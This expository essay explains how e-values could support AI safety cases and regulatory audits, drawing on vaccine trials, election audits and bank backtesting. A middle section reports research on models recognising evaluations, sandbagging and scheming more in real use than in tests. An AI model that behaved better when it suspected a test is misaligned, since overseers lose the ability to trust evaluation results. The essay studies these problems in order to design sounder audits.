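A 5% error limit caps the share of unsafe models that pass the test, so a pass does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 900 are unsafe. If 5% of the unsafe models and 80% of the safe ones pass, then 45 unsafe and 80 safe models pass, and 36% of the approved models are unsafe even though the test stayed within its limit.

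The second quantity depends on what people believed beforehand. In the simplest case, the rate can only be 0.5% or 2%. The e-value is then a likelihood ratio, and Bayes's theorem gives

odds of safe afterwards = odds of safe beforehand × e-value.

| Probability of safe beforehand | Probability of safe after an e-value of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 17% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about which number measures evidence best. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) compares e-values with p-values, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors on 21 criteria drawn from rival schools. One school holds that a measure of evidence must limit how often it misleads. Likelihoodists hold that evidence always compares two hypotheses and depends only on how probable each makes the observed data. Bayesians measure evidence by the Bayes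 factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds of one hypothesis against another.

If each hypothesis is a single rate, the likelihood ratio, the Bayes factor and the best e-value are the same number. They differ when a hypothesis covers a range of rates. A Bayes factor averages over the range using a prior distribution, while an e-value must be valid at every rate in the null hypothesis.

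The difference can be large. Suppose an analyst compares "below 2%" with "at least 2%" and treats all rates within each range as equally likely. Then 16 clean answers give a Bayes factor of 20 in favour of safety. But a model with a rate of exactly 2%, which counts as unsafe, has a 72% chance of producing 16 clean answers. The Bayes factor is large because the analyst spread the unsafe hypothesis over rates up to 100%, and 16 clean answers easily rule out the high ones. A Bayesian could fairly object that nobody should hold that prior about a modern language model. But then somebody has to check the prior, whereas the e-value's guarantee doesn't depend on one.

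Critics of e-values object that they aren't unique. After the same 198 clean prompts, an auditor who bet on 0.5% reports an e-value of 20, and one who bet on 1% reports 7.5. Chugg and colleagues respond that analysts also have to choose among p-values and priors, but concede that statisticians agree more on what makes a good p-value than on what makes a good e-value. For a safety case, registering the bet in advance seems adequate, because auditors still choose the bet but can't do so after seeing the answers.

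A low e-value need not support the null, but in special cases it can carry some information. In the running example, an e-value of 1/20 against "unsafe" has a reciprocal of 20, which is a valid e-value against "the rate is at most 0.5%". But the true rate could still be 1.5%, which is safe.

Chugg and colleagues find that e-values combine attractive features of the other three measures. Two of the researchers helped develop e-values, and the team says that the 21 criteria are not a scorecard. For safety cases, the most important features are probably the error limit and the freedom to keep adding data, and e-values do well on both.

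### The case for Bayesian confidence

E-values don't give the probability that a safety claim is true. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that a decision-maker reading "this system poses no unacceptable risk" will want to know that probability. Knowing it would also help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

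Bayesian methods can also use evidence other than tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car might have a simple backup system that engineers have verified thoroughly. Ignoring that verification would waste knowledge, but turning it into a full prior distribution would mean making up details. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor makes one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver". The result is the lowest final confidence given by any prior that fits the statement.

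With that 90% starting confidence, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. With 10% starting confidence, it takes 476 million miles. RAND's figure of 275 million is between the two.

When there are no failures, the method is closely related to betting. The lowest final odds are the starting odds multiplied by the e-value for a bet on the target rate. After 69 million miles, that e-value is only 2.1, but multiplying it by starting odds of 9 to 1 gives final odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. The same formula applies to the running example, with a target rate of 0.5%.

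| Starting confidence that the rate is at most 0.5% | Clean prompts for 95% confidence that it is below 2% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50 |
| 50% | 194 |
| 10% | 339 |
| None used (e-value of 20) | 198 |

The two approaches agree about what clean test data contribute but disagree about whether anything else should count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes the Bayesian method and notes that it could reduce testing to a feasible level if assessors already have fairly high confidence in the vehicle.

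The weak point is the starting confidence. A language model has no verified backup system of the kind Zhao and colleagues have in mind, and a developer has a motive to start at 90%. The method also requires much more evidence after a failure than a standard Bayesian calculation does. After one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for the standard calculation. A prior chosen to be cautious about one quantity, such as the average failure rate, can also give overoptimistic answers about another.

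Confidence in a safety case also falls as the number of claims that must all hold grows. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks in which seven parts all had to hold. Each part needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. They doubt that developers can reach that level, particularly where a part depends on predictions about the future. If seven independent claims each start at even odds, an e-value of 20 for each gives 95% confidence in each claim but only about 71% in all seven. Raising the overall confidence to 95% would require an e-value of nearly 140 for each claim.

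Some safety engineers avoid probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts resolved doubts. In this method, "5 out of 8" means that five of eight known objections have been answered, but the method does not determine how much each answer should raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed a widely used framework for safety cases, hold that confidence cannot be reduced to a single measurement, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

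A sensible compromise would be for auditors to publish e-values and counts, and for decision-makers to state their starting odds. Anyone could then see how much of the final confidence came from the tests and how much from the starting odds.

### Doubts that more prompts cannot remove

The figures so far concern prompts from a fixed pool. Suppose the pool leaves out long conversations, which make up a tenth of real use. If the failure rate is 0.5% on everything else, the overall rate exceeds 2% when long conversations fail more than 15.5% of the time. Testing a million prompts from the pool would not reveal this, because none of them would be long conversations.

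Records of real use can mislead too if they lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening for no reason. If the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously. A log of an AI assistant's failures has the same defect if it doesn't distinguish needless refusals from harmful answers.

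A different difficulty affects claims that a model *cannot* do something, such as plan a cyberattack. Testers have to draw the ability out with good instructions and tools, which researchers call elicitation. If 198 attempts with poor instructions all fail, the e-value against the hypothesis that the model succeeds at least 2% of the time is 20, but only for those instructions, and an attacker may find better ones. If three auditors use the same weak method, they can correctly multiply their e-values, but the combined result still applies only to that method.

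*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models tell test transcripts from real ones, and found that question wording chosen for one model could work badly on another. Choosing the wording separately for each model raised the measured ability by up to 8 percentage points. Models may also underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging.

### When the model recognises the test

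Models' ability to tell tests from real use threatens safety cases. Li and colleagues measured this ability by giving 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asking where each came from. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can make the distinction when asked, not how often they make it unprompted.

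Other evidence suggests that models do recognize tests, sometimes without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anthropic that found signs of test recognition inside a model on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. Counting only the cases where a model writes that it is being tested therefore gives a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also cautions.

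Whether recognition changes behaviour is less settled.

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| *Value Leakage* | Telling models that a prompt was a test greatly reduced bias in almost all of them |
| *SayDo* | One model controlling a robot acted unsafely in 24% of runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others |
| Schoen and colleagues | Reasoning about being tested made covert actions less frequent |
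| Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff | Stated awareness had little effect on benchmark behaviour in open-weight models |

*Value Leakage* (2026) describes a controlled experiment, so its result is strong evidence that a test label can matter, although being told about a test differs from suspecting one. The gap in *SayDo* (2026) is only a correlation, since a model may be more suspicious in situations where it would have been careful anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and reports no systematic influence on outcomes. In one of its runs, the model reasoned that the scene was a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then concluded that the test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work suggesting that models that have learned about safety tests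 in training may behave more safely in them without mentioning a test.

The evidence shows that a safety case can't assume a model behaves the same in tests as outside them, though it doesn't show that every model behaves better in tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

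Pooling makes the problem worse. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of the prompts it identifies as tests and 5% of those it identifies as real. After 1,000 test prompts, the e-value against the hypothesis that the harmful-answer rate is at least 2% will typically be about 3,600, and every further audit will multiply it. That is valid evidence about the rate in tests, but a safety case that cites it to claim a rate below 2% in real use will be wrong.

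Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't expose a gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both, so auditors have to measure the two settings separately. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%, but in 25% of real use.

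E-values can help account for a model that behaves differently in tests than in use. If the failure rate in use is at least 2%, then either the rate in tests is at least 1%, or the rate in use is at least one percentage point higher than in tests. An auditor can bet against each possibility and report the smaller e-value, as with two versions of a model. The first bet needs about 400 prompts without a failure if the auditor bets that the rate is 0.25%. For the second, the auditor gives the model pairs of similar tasks, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and bets on the difference in failure rates. This takes very roughly 800 pairs if the true rate is 0.5% in both settings.

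The method works only if the model treats the second task in each pair as real use, and this will be harder to ensure as models get better at detecting tests. Some tests for dangerous behavior, such as a staged opportunity to sabotage a laboratory, may have no counterpart in ordinary use to compare with.

Random samples of answers that the model has already given to real users avoid the unrepresentative pool and most of the recognition problem, but they exist only after release. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on self-driving cars that handles this by releasing in stages. A small fleet limits the harm at first, and each period of safe driving supports a claim strong enough to justify the next expansion. An e-process on sampled answers could justify expanding a language model's release in the same way, but supporting a failure rate limit of 1 in 10,000 would still require people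 or a corrected AI judge to grade about 30,000 answers.

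## Do e-values suit audits required by regulators?

Developers choose the claims in their own safety cases and decide how much evidence is enough. A regulator could make those choices instead. Someone has to make them before an e-value test begins, because the test requires a null hypothesis to bet against and a threshold for acting on the result.

### What current rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most detailed rules on outside testing. The Code is voluntary, and providers of the most capable models can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Before releasing a model, signatories must normally have both their own staff and independent evaluators test it. They may skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one already accepted, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators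 and failed to appoint any. After release, they must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards.

Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers and leave a safety margin, but they choose the numbers themselves. Statistical significance and power appear only in the glossary, among examples of how to show that an evaluation is sound. To count as "similarly safe", a new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error" that the Code does not quantify.

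Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how the Commission will obtain access to models and appoint experts, but its articles on evaluations contain no statistical standard. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that separate rules for certain high-risk AI systems will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

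In the United States, early drafts of New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, required third-party audits, but the final versions of that law and California's do not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York developers will have to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires yearly independent audits of large AI companies, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes these as audits of safety practices. An auditor can check whether a company followed its procedures without estimating any failure rate.

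New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must have checked the software for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. With no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The city doesn't require auditors to test whether chance could explain the gap, and it doesn't set a passing ratio.

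| Rules | Outside evaluation | Nearest thing to a statistical standard |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Before and after release, with exceptions | Significance and power, as examples of rigour |
| California | No required audit | The developer's own published framework |
| New York State, from January 2027 | No required audit, but developers disclose any outside role | The developer's own published framework |
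| Illinois | Yearly audit | The developer's safety practices |
| New York City | Yearly bias audit of hiring software | Impact ratio, with no pass mark |

None of these rules appears to set a null hypothesis, a false-alarm rate or a method for combining auditors' results. New York City comes closest to a pooling rule, since it lets an auditor combine hiring records from several employers that use the same software.

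Developers have done little to define how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and all 12 scored below 25% on this measure. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

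Some regulators could set numerical requirements without new legislation. For example, the amended RAISE Act gives New York's financial regulator broad rulemaking power (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

### The vaccine example

A regulator can fix the main quantities and leave the statistical method to applicants, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did for COVID-19 vaccines. In guidance issued on 30 June 2020, before any large vaccine trial had reported results, the FDA asked for an estimated efficacy of at least 50% and evidence against the null hypothesis that efficacy was at most 30%. It also advised on which infections to count. The vaccine bet by ter Schure and Grünwald, described earlier, uses these two percentages.

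If efficacy is 30%, a vaccinated person has 70% of an unvaccinated person's risk. With groups of equal size, the next infection is in the vaccine group with probability 70/170, or 0.41. At 50% efficacy, that probability is 50/150, or 0.33. The multipliers are therefore 0.33/0.41, about 0.81, for an infection in the vaccine group and 0.67/0.59, about 1.13, for one in the placebo group. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had eight of the first kind and 162 of the second, so the stake grew by a factor of

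0.81^8 × 1.13^162 ≈ 118 million (with unrounded multipliers).

The gap between the 30% null and the 50% target matters as much as either number. A vaccine with 50% efficacy would typically need about 230 infections to reach a wealth of 20, while one with results like Pfizer's would need fewer than 30. If a vaccine had 40% efficacy, this bet would slowly lose wealth, even though the vaccine beats the null. The FDA told companies which vaccines were worth testing by setting a target as well as a null.

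### What an AI regulator would have to fix

The choice of null hypothesis depends on who carries the burden of proof. Signatories of the EU Code may release a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, so the natural null is "unsafe", such as a harmful-answer rate of at least 2%. The Commission must show an infringement to fine a provider, so the natural null in that case is "safe". The regulator also has to decide what happens if neither test reaches its threshold, as with the earlier audit that found four harmful answers in 200.

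The number of prompts an audit needs depends on the smallest difference the regulator wants it to detect. An auditor who tests the hypothesis that a model's rate is at least 2%, and bets on 0.5%, typically needs about 370 prompts if the true rate is 0.5%. If the regulator wants to recognise models with a rate of 1.5% as safe, the auditor needs to bet on 1.5% and will typically need about 4,300 prompts at that rate.

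Two auditors test different claims if they sample from different populations of prompts or grade harm by different rules. The EU Code asks providers to include in their reports at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples help an official understand a test, but five harmless answers raise the e-value by only about 8%.

Because the pooled e-values are multiplied together, one bad bet can ruin the combined result. If anyone may contribute, an auditor friendly to the developer could place such a bet deliberately. The regulator can prevent this by prescribing the bet or by letting each contributor stake at most half of the current wealth. It also needs a register of audits that have started, so that nobody can hide unwelcome results.

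Under Ville's inequality, a regulator can apply several thresholds to one e-process instead of picking a single α, with more serious consequences when wealth crosses higher thresholds. The schedule below is an invented example for the test against "safe".

| Wealth reaches | Highest chance of this if the model is safe | Typical prompts needed at a true rate of 5% | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 180 | Order more tests |
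| 100 | 1% | 280 | Require the provider to explain or fix the fault |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 420 | Restrict the model |

Going from the first response to the last takes only about 240 more prompts, because wealth grows exponentially.

Numbers like these may be hard to choose. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. It seems wiser to set the numbers in regulations that officials can revise than in a statute, provided that revisions apply only to prompts auditors haven't yet drawn.

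### Election audits

Election officials in several American states already use sequential tests to make binding decisions. In a risk-limiting audit, they check a random sample of paper ballots to see whether the announced winner really won. The null hypothesis is that the announced outcome is wrong. The risk limit is the highest permitted chance of confirming a wrong outcome, so it corresponds to the significance level α.

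BRAVO, a method that Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published in 2012, works like the bets described here. Suppose the announced winner of a two-candidate race got 55% of the votes. If the outcome is wrong, the winner's true share is at most 50%. Each sampled ballot for the winner multiplies wealth by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. With a risk limit of 5%, officials may stop when wealth reaches 20, which typically takes about 600 ballots if the announced share is right. With an announced share of 51%, it takes about 15,000. If wealth never reaches 20, officials count every ballot by hand, and that count decides the outcome.

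In 2017, Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audits required by law, and other states, including Rhode Island, have adopted similar laws. Colorado compares individual paper ballots with the machine's record of each one, which reduces the sample in a 55–45 race to roughly 60 ballots if there are no errors. After counties submit their records, officials roll ten-sided dice in public to choose the random seed, so nobody can know beforehand which ballots will be in the sample.

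Audits of statewide races also have to combine samples from different places. In 2022, Jacob Spertus and Stark proposed considering every way of dividing the votes between places that would make the overall outcome wrong. For each division, they multiply the evidence from all the places, and they report the smallest product. AI auditors could use the same approach to test the average failure rate across laboratories, even if the laboratories run different numbers of prompts.

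Election audits are only partly comparable to AI audits. Ballots don't change during an audit, and everyone agrees on which ones belong to the election. More importantly, officials who remain uncertain can always count every ballot. An AI auditor can't test every future conversation, so a regulator would need another fallback, such as a smaller release with more monitoring.

### Bank risk models

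Bank supervisors monitor risk models that banks have a motive to present as safe. Under the international Basel rules, a bank forecasts a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count the days when losses exceed the forecast, called exceptions, over 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone and ten or more in a red zone, with higher capital requirements as exceptions accumulate. If exceptions are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of five or more and about a 0.03% chance of ten or more. This official test uses a fixed window and does not use e-values.

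Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel proposed an e-value alternative in 2022, which they call e-backtesting. One version tests forecasts of expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Let z be the bank's forecast of the loss that marks the start of those worst days, and r its forecast of the expected shortfall. The day's e-value is

(loss − z) / (0.025 × (r − z))

if the loss exceeds z, and zero otherwise. If both forecasts are right, this averages exactly 1.

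Suppose z is €10 million and r is €12 million. A loss of €15 million gives an e-value of 5/(0.025 × 2) = 100. A supervisor who stakes 1% of current wealth each day would lose that 1% on an ordinary day but would almost double their wealth on the day of this loss. The supervisor needs only the forecasts and losses, not the bank's model, much as an AI auditor may see only a system's answers. E-backtesting is still a research proposal, and no bank regulator appears to have adopted it as a legal test.

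### Making unsafe applications unprofitable

A 5% error limit may not discourage a developer who knows that a model is unsafe from seeking approval. Suppose an audit costs the developer $1 million and permission to release the model is worth $100 million. An unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing brings in $5 million on average, which is more than the audit costs, so the developer can expect to profit by applying.

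Stephen Bates, Michael Jordan, Michael Sklar and Jake Soloff studied this problem in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), with drug approval as their main example. They asked which contracts leave applicants with ineffective products no expected profit. Let C be the applicant's cost and W the reward, which depends on the test data. An applicant with an ineffective product makes no profit on average exactly when

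expected value of W under the null ≤ C,

which means that W/C is an e-value. Conversely, any e-value E gives such a contract if the regulator pays C × E. The applicant's payoff is then literally the result of a bet against the claim that the product is ineffective.

The regulator can offer several bets and let the applicant choose, because no choice makes an ineffective product profitable on average. A developer that knows its model fails 1% of the time would bet on that rate, while one with a better model would bet on a lower rate, such as 0.5%. The developer's private knowledge makes the test more powerful without weakening the error limit.

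For a simple approval, the reward is all or nothing, so the error limit can be at most C divided by the value of approval. In the example, that is 1%, which requires a wealth of 100. If approval is worth $1 billion, the required wealth is 1,000. With a bet on 0.5%, a model would then need 455 clean prompts, up from 198 at the 5% limit, which is still a modest test. The regulator could instead keep the 5% limit and ask for a deposit that the developer loses if the model doesn't pass. With approval worth $100 million and a deposit of $10 million, an unsafe applicant with a 5% chance of passing would lose about $5.5 million on average, including C.

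Retries would undo this deterrent against unsafe applicants if the regulator treated each retry as a new test. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each time, it is more likely than not to pass within 14 attempts. An e-process avoids this problem if each new audit starts with the wealth left from the last one. The regulator would still need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one.

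*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) considers applicants who are themselves unsure whether their product works. The applicant runs a series of trials and decides after each one whether to continue and how large the next should be. The regulator multiplies the e-values from the trials. If the result reaches a threshold set in advance, the regulator approves the product and repays part of the applicant's costs.

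Their e-value for X successes in n trials is

e^X / (1 + b(e − 1))^n,

where b is the minimum success rate and e is about 2.718. For a standard of 98% harmless answers, each harmless answer would multiply wealth by about 1.013 and each harmful one by 0.37. This is equivalent to a bet on a harmful-answer rate of about 0.75%.

Artola Velasco and colleagues show how to calculate the applicant's best strategy and the subsidy that benefits society most. In simulations based on antibiotic development, their protocol raised the benefit to society by more than 35% over standard single-stage trials. The subsidy is probably less relevant to large AI developers, for whom the cost of testing a few hundred prompts is small. It may matter more for small companies or for tests that need many expert graders.

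Both approaches assume that the applicant needs approval and can walk away. The EU Code lets the provider decide whether to release a model, and the American laws discussed here don't create a licence that a provider could apply for. The results would fit a licensing system better than yearly audits of models already on the market.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

These incentive results also assume that the test data are honest. The developer may have chosen and paid the person who grades the answers, and a few lenient grades can change the outcome. Suppose an auditor tests 400 prompts, finds four harmful answers, and bets against the claim that the model is unsafe, using a harmful-answer rate of 0.5% as the alternative. The e-value is 1.6. If the auditor excuses two of the four answers as borderline, the e-value rises to 26 and the model passes.

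An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays auditors affects what they report. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those working under the usual system to falsely report that a plant met the pollution standard. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment alone contributed.

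Under the EU Code, evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider, but the provider still appoints them. When the Commission evaluates a model, it appoints the experts itself. It must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, but these don't automatically exclude the expert. For audits whose e-values will be pooled, a regulator could go further by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a levy on developers and having a second person regrade some answers without seeing the first verdict.

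### Can a developer recognise the auditor?

A developer who can identify an auditor's account could give it a safer version of the model. Every e-value from that account would then be valid evidence about the safer version, not the one other users get, and multiplying e-values from several recognisable auditors would compound the error.

European rules address part of this problem. Signatories of the Code may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without permission. The Commission may order a provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, and may request the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Disabling logs keeps the provider from studying the tests afterwards, but doesn't by itself stop the provider from treating an auditor's account differently.

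A regulator could also send prompts through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers with those from official access, using a test for behavioural change like the one by Richter and colleagues. If the test detects a difference, official results may not describe what customers receive. The comparison doesn't help if the model itself recognises test questions, which can happen through any account.

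A developer who sees the running e-value rise during a sequential test for faults could change the model before the e-value reaches the threshold. The regulator should therefore keep the running e-value confidential until it reaches a threshold or the audit ends, and check which version of the model produced each answer.

### Would a threshold survive a legal challenge?

With a fixed threshold, a finding can depend on a single answer, and the developer may go to court over it. In the running example, ten harmful answers in 200 give an e-value of 25.9 against the claim that the model is safe. If the developer persuades a court that one of the ten was harmless, the e-value falls to 10.1, below the threshold, and the finding no longer holds.

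Every numerical standard has this problem, including p-values and speed limits. But with e-values the regulator can respond to a close result by collecting more data, which would give the developer a second ground for complaint if the result were a p-value from a fixed sample. The regulator can also have a panel settle doubtful grades before anyone calculates the wealth, and wait until the wealth reaches at least 100 before imposing a serious penalty.

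A developer could challenge the choice of bet more easily than the threshold, by pointing out that a bet on 10% would have turned the same data into a much smaller e-value. The regulator's best answer is a record showing that it published the bet before anyone drew the prompts. Such records would be important under European procedure anyway, because the Commission must give providers at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and outside experts working for the provider can normally inspect the file under confidentiality terms.

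Urgent cases need a lower standard of evidence. The Commission may temporarily keep a model off the market when there is a risk of serious damage and a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning one that holds at first sight. Requiring a wealth of 1,000 for that decision would make little sense.

### Whom does the error limit protect?

If the null hypothesis is "safe", the error limit protects developers from false accusations but gives the public no guarantee about missed faults. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and one look at the end, the test missed a model with a 5% failure rate about 45% of the time.

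The regulator can reverse the protection by making "unsafe" the null hypothesis. At most 5% of unsafe models would then pass. Weak tests would hurt developers, because a safe model might fail for lack of evidence, so developers would have a reason to pay for larger samples.

The regulator can also limit the chances of both wrongly passing a model and wrongly failing one. Suppose it uses the bet on 0.5% against the claim that the rate is at least 2%. If wealth reaches 20, the model passes. If wealth falls to 1/20, the model fails, because the reciprocal is then an e-value of 20 against the claim that the rate is at most 0.5%. A model with a rate of 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing, and a model with a rate of 0.5% or less has at most a 5% chance of failing. This is Wald's sequential test. It reaches a decision with probability 1 and takes a few hundred prompts on average, whatever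 the true rate. Models with rates between 0.5% and 2% may pass or fail, so the regulator should choose the two rates with that in mind.

### Can officials use the result?

Few officials have seen an e-value, and some would probably read an e-value of 20 as a 95% probability that a model is safe. They also have limited time. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pooling evidence could let a small office build on other auditors' work, but someone would have to check that those auditors used fresh prompts and reported everything.

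An official doesn't need to understand the mathematics to apply a published schedule of responses. Election staff in Colorado follow software instructions on which ballots to examine and when they may stop. The report to a minister or judge could give the numbers of prompts and harmful answers, the permitted failure rate and the chance that an unsafe model would pass, with the e-value in a technical annex.

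No study seems to have tested whether regulators understand e-values better than p-values. A sensible first step would be a pilot in which a regulator calculates e-values alongside its usual analysis for a year or two, with no legal consequences, and records how often the two would have led to different decisions. Californian counties began piloting risk-limiting election audits in 2008, nine years before Colorado used them statewide.
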